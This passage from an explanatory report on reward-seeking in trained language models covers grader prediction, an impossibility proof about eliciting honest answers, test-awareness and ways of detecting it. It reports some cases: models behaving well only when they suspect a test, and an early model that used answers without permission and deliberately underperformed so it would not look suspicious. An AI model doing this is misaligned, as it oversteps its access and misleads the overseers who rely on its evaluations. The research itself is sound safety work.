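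Variety may even make the problem worse, because training spreads habits that succeed more often. Suppose a model tries to work out what the grader wants in 10% of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training replaces the mix of attempts with the mix among the successful ones, the share rises to 12% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty, but it would stay at zero if it started there.

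*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this kind of arithmetic on small language models. It labelled each possible response as having a trait or not, and varied how strongly the trait correlated with the quality that earned reward. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and less common when they correlated negatively, while a trait that no response showed could not change. The results closely matched the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its covariance with success.

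Suppose each environment also has a trick that works only there and raises success by 30%, while predicting the grader raises it by 20%. The table assumes that skill at predicting graders carries over fully between environments, and shows how much each habit grows in 20 rounds relative to attempts that use neither.

| Training | Growth of each local trick | Growth of predicting the grader |
|---|---|---|
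| 20 rounds in one environment | 1.3²⁰ ≈ 190 times | 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 times |
| 2 rounds in each of ten environments | 1.3² ≈ 1.7 times | 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 times |

Both rows use the same amount of training, but spreading it across more environments gives each local trick less reinforcement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

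Varied training should also favor trying to do what the user asks over local tricks, because that strategy works across environments too. The prediction therefore allows that varied training may not always produce reward-seekers. But variety does not favor the intended goal over approval where the two agree, and where they disagree, training rewards seeking approval. The o3 results cannot test the prediction because they follow one run and do not compare runs with more and less varied tasks.

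### Honest answers and predicted verdicts

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a grader may not solve the problem even if it is always right in training and so never rewards the wrong thing there. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe.

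Their example is a model that judges whether code is correct, trained on the verdicts of a human engineer. The proof uses these definitions:

- A variable Y, such as whether the code is correct, is latent for the developers if they do not observe it directly. Their feedback then cannot depend directly on Y.
- An answer y is truthful if Y = y.
- An answer y is honest if the agent's own model of the world, M^A, makes y at least as probable as any other value ŷ, given what the agent observes, o: Pr_{M^A}(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_{M^A}(Y = ŷ | o).
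- An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on every one of them.
- An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge to be true.
- A training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. It also assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make some elsewhere. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof is short:

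1. In training, the evaluator's verdict always matches the best answer. Rewarding the best answer and rewarding agreement with the evaluator therefore favour exactly the same policies.
2. An agent that aims at agreement everywhere is thus robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it.
3. On some distribution outside training, the evaluator is wrong about a question. The agent gives the evaluator's answer, although its own model of the world points to another.

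If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, a stronger result holds. Under some further technical conditions, every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. An engineer who always overlooks the same kind of bug would have this effect, but one who makes mistakes at random might not, because an agent cannot match errors it cannot predict.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. A real training algorithm favours some solutions over others, and it might learn honesty more easily than a model of the evaluator, or less easily. The theorem does not settle which, so it shows that good feedback cannot guarantee honesty, not that dishonesty is likely. It also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as feedback based on a model's internal representations. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and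 its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both.

A test that could separate the two kinds of agent needs code that the engineer misjudges:

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent that knows the truth | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
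| Has a subtle bug that the engineer misses | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Adding such code is not enough if the engineer also grades the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pieces of code have subtle bugs that the engineer misses. Under the engineer's grading, the simulator would score 100% and the honest agent 95%. The tester needs another way to know the right answers, such as planting the bugs.

The agent must also be able to find the bug, since an agent that overlooks it and answers "correct" has made an honest mistake. A tester could check this by asking the agent, in a separate task, for an input that crashes the program.

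Finally, the agent must expect the engineer to judge it. If an evaluation simulator suspects that the tester planted the bug, it will predict the tester's verdict instead, report the bug, and pass. A test of honesty therefore depends on what the agent believes about its judge, and the synthetic documents change that belief.

### Signs of being tested

Tests have features that ordinary use often lacks, such as an invented company, a neat moral dilemma or a grading script left in a folder. A model that behaves well only when it notices these signs can pass tests that contain them. Changing a test's topic, language or difficulty would not reveal the problem if the signs remained.

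Models already respond to these signs. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict between grader and users in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style users preferred. A tester looking only at the code would have concluded that neither model was seeking reward.

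In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found related effects when Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly trained models not to scheme. Models were less likely to act covertly when they reasoned that someone was testing them. The training also generalised worse when models were more aware of their graders while being trained. One explanation is that such models learn what the graders want in those situations and keep their other habits.

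Anthropic's 2026 system cards, its reports on new models, contain similar evidence from inside the models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

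Awareness of a grader does not always have serious effects. When Anthropic suppressed a later model's internal representations of grader awareness, the model's reward fell, but its behaviour changed mostly in style and presentation. Anthropic saw no egregious rise in misaligned behaviour. A model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so a tester has to check whether noticing changes the model's behaviour.

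### Realistic tests and data from deployment

To check whether signs of a test change a model's behaviour, a tester could take a real coding request, keep one version as it was, and add a grading script to the other. If the model cuts corners equally often in both, the script probably does not affect this behaviour. If it cuts corners only in the version without the script, the usual tests have made its behaviour look better than it is.

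More realistic tests help for the same reason, but testers can remove only the signs of a test that they recognise. A model may detect others, much as networks could identify a hospital from almost any part of an X-ray. If the model's written reasoning doesn't mention any signs, that is only weak evidence that it noticed none, as the activation monitor showed for Claude Opus 4.8.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that developers should look for reward-seeking during training as well as after release, because a fully trained reward-seeker may score highly on alignment tests. Comparing checkpoints also removes some sources of error. For example, if the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users, that bias affects every checkpoint and cannot by itself explain a change between them. The method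 may stop working as models become more capable, because they may learn to recognise planted beliefs as well as planted prompts.

Records of real use avoid the artificial setting of a test and include situations that no tester imagined. But cases where the grader's approval and the intended result require different answers may be rare. If they occur in one conversation in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 100,000 conversations will see about ten, and may not recognise them, because answers that fool the grader can also fool the reviewer. Real use also doesn't remove the incentive to seek a grader's approval if the model predicts that its developer will monitor conversations.

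Deployment shows how a model's work performs later, which a grader cannot. Code that passed every unit test may later fail for its users, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. A developer can collect such failures and look for cases where the model won approval for work that did not do its job. These failures alone don't show whether the model knew about the fault, so the developer still has to give it similar code, ask it to find the bug, and check whether it can.
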